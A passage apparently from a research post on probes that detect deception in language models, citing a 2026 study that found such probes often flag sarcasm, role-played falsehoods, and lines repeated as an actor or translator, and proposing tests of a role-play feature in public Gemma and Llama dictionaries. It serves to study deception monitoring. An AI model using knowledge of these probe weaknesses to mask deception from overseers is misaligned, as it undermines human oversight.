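The study closest to the insertion test used probes. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misaligned models needs stronger evidence, collected replies that look deceptive but aren't, including sarcasm, false statements in the voice of an alien or a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model repeats as an actor in rehearsal or passes on as a translator. Existing deception probes often flagged these replies. The actor's and translator's lines are good additions to the pump example because the actor pretends to assert the words, while the translator only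 reports them.

No published study appears to have run the whole sequence of tests on a role-play feature. The models and dictionaries behind Gemma 133 and Llama 101460 are public, so the main work left is writing the texts.
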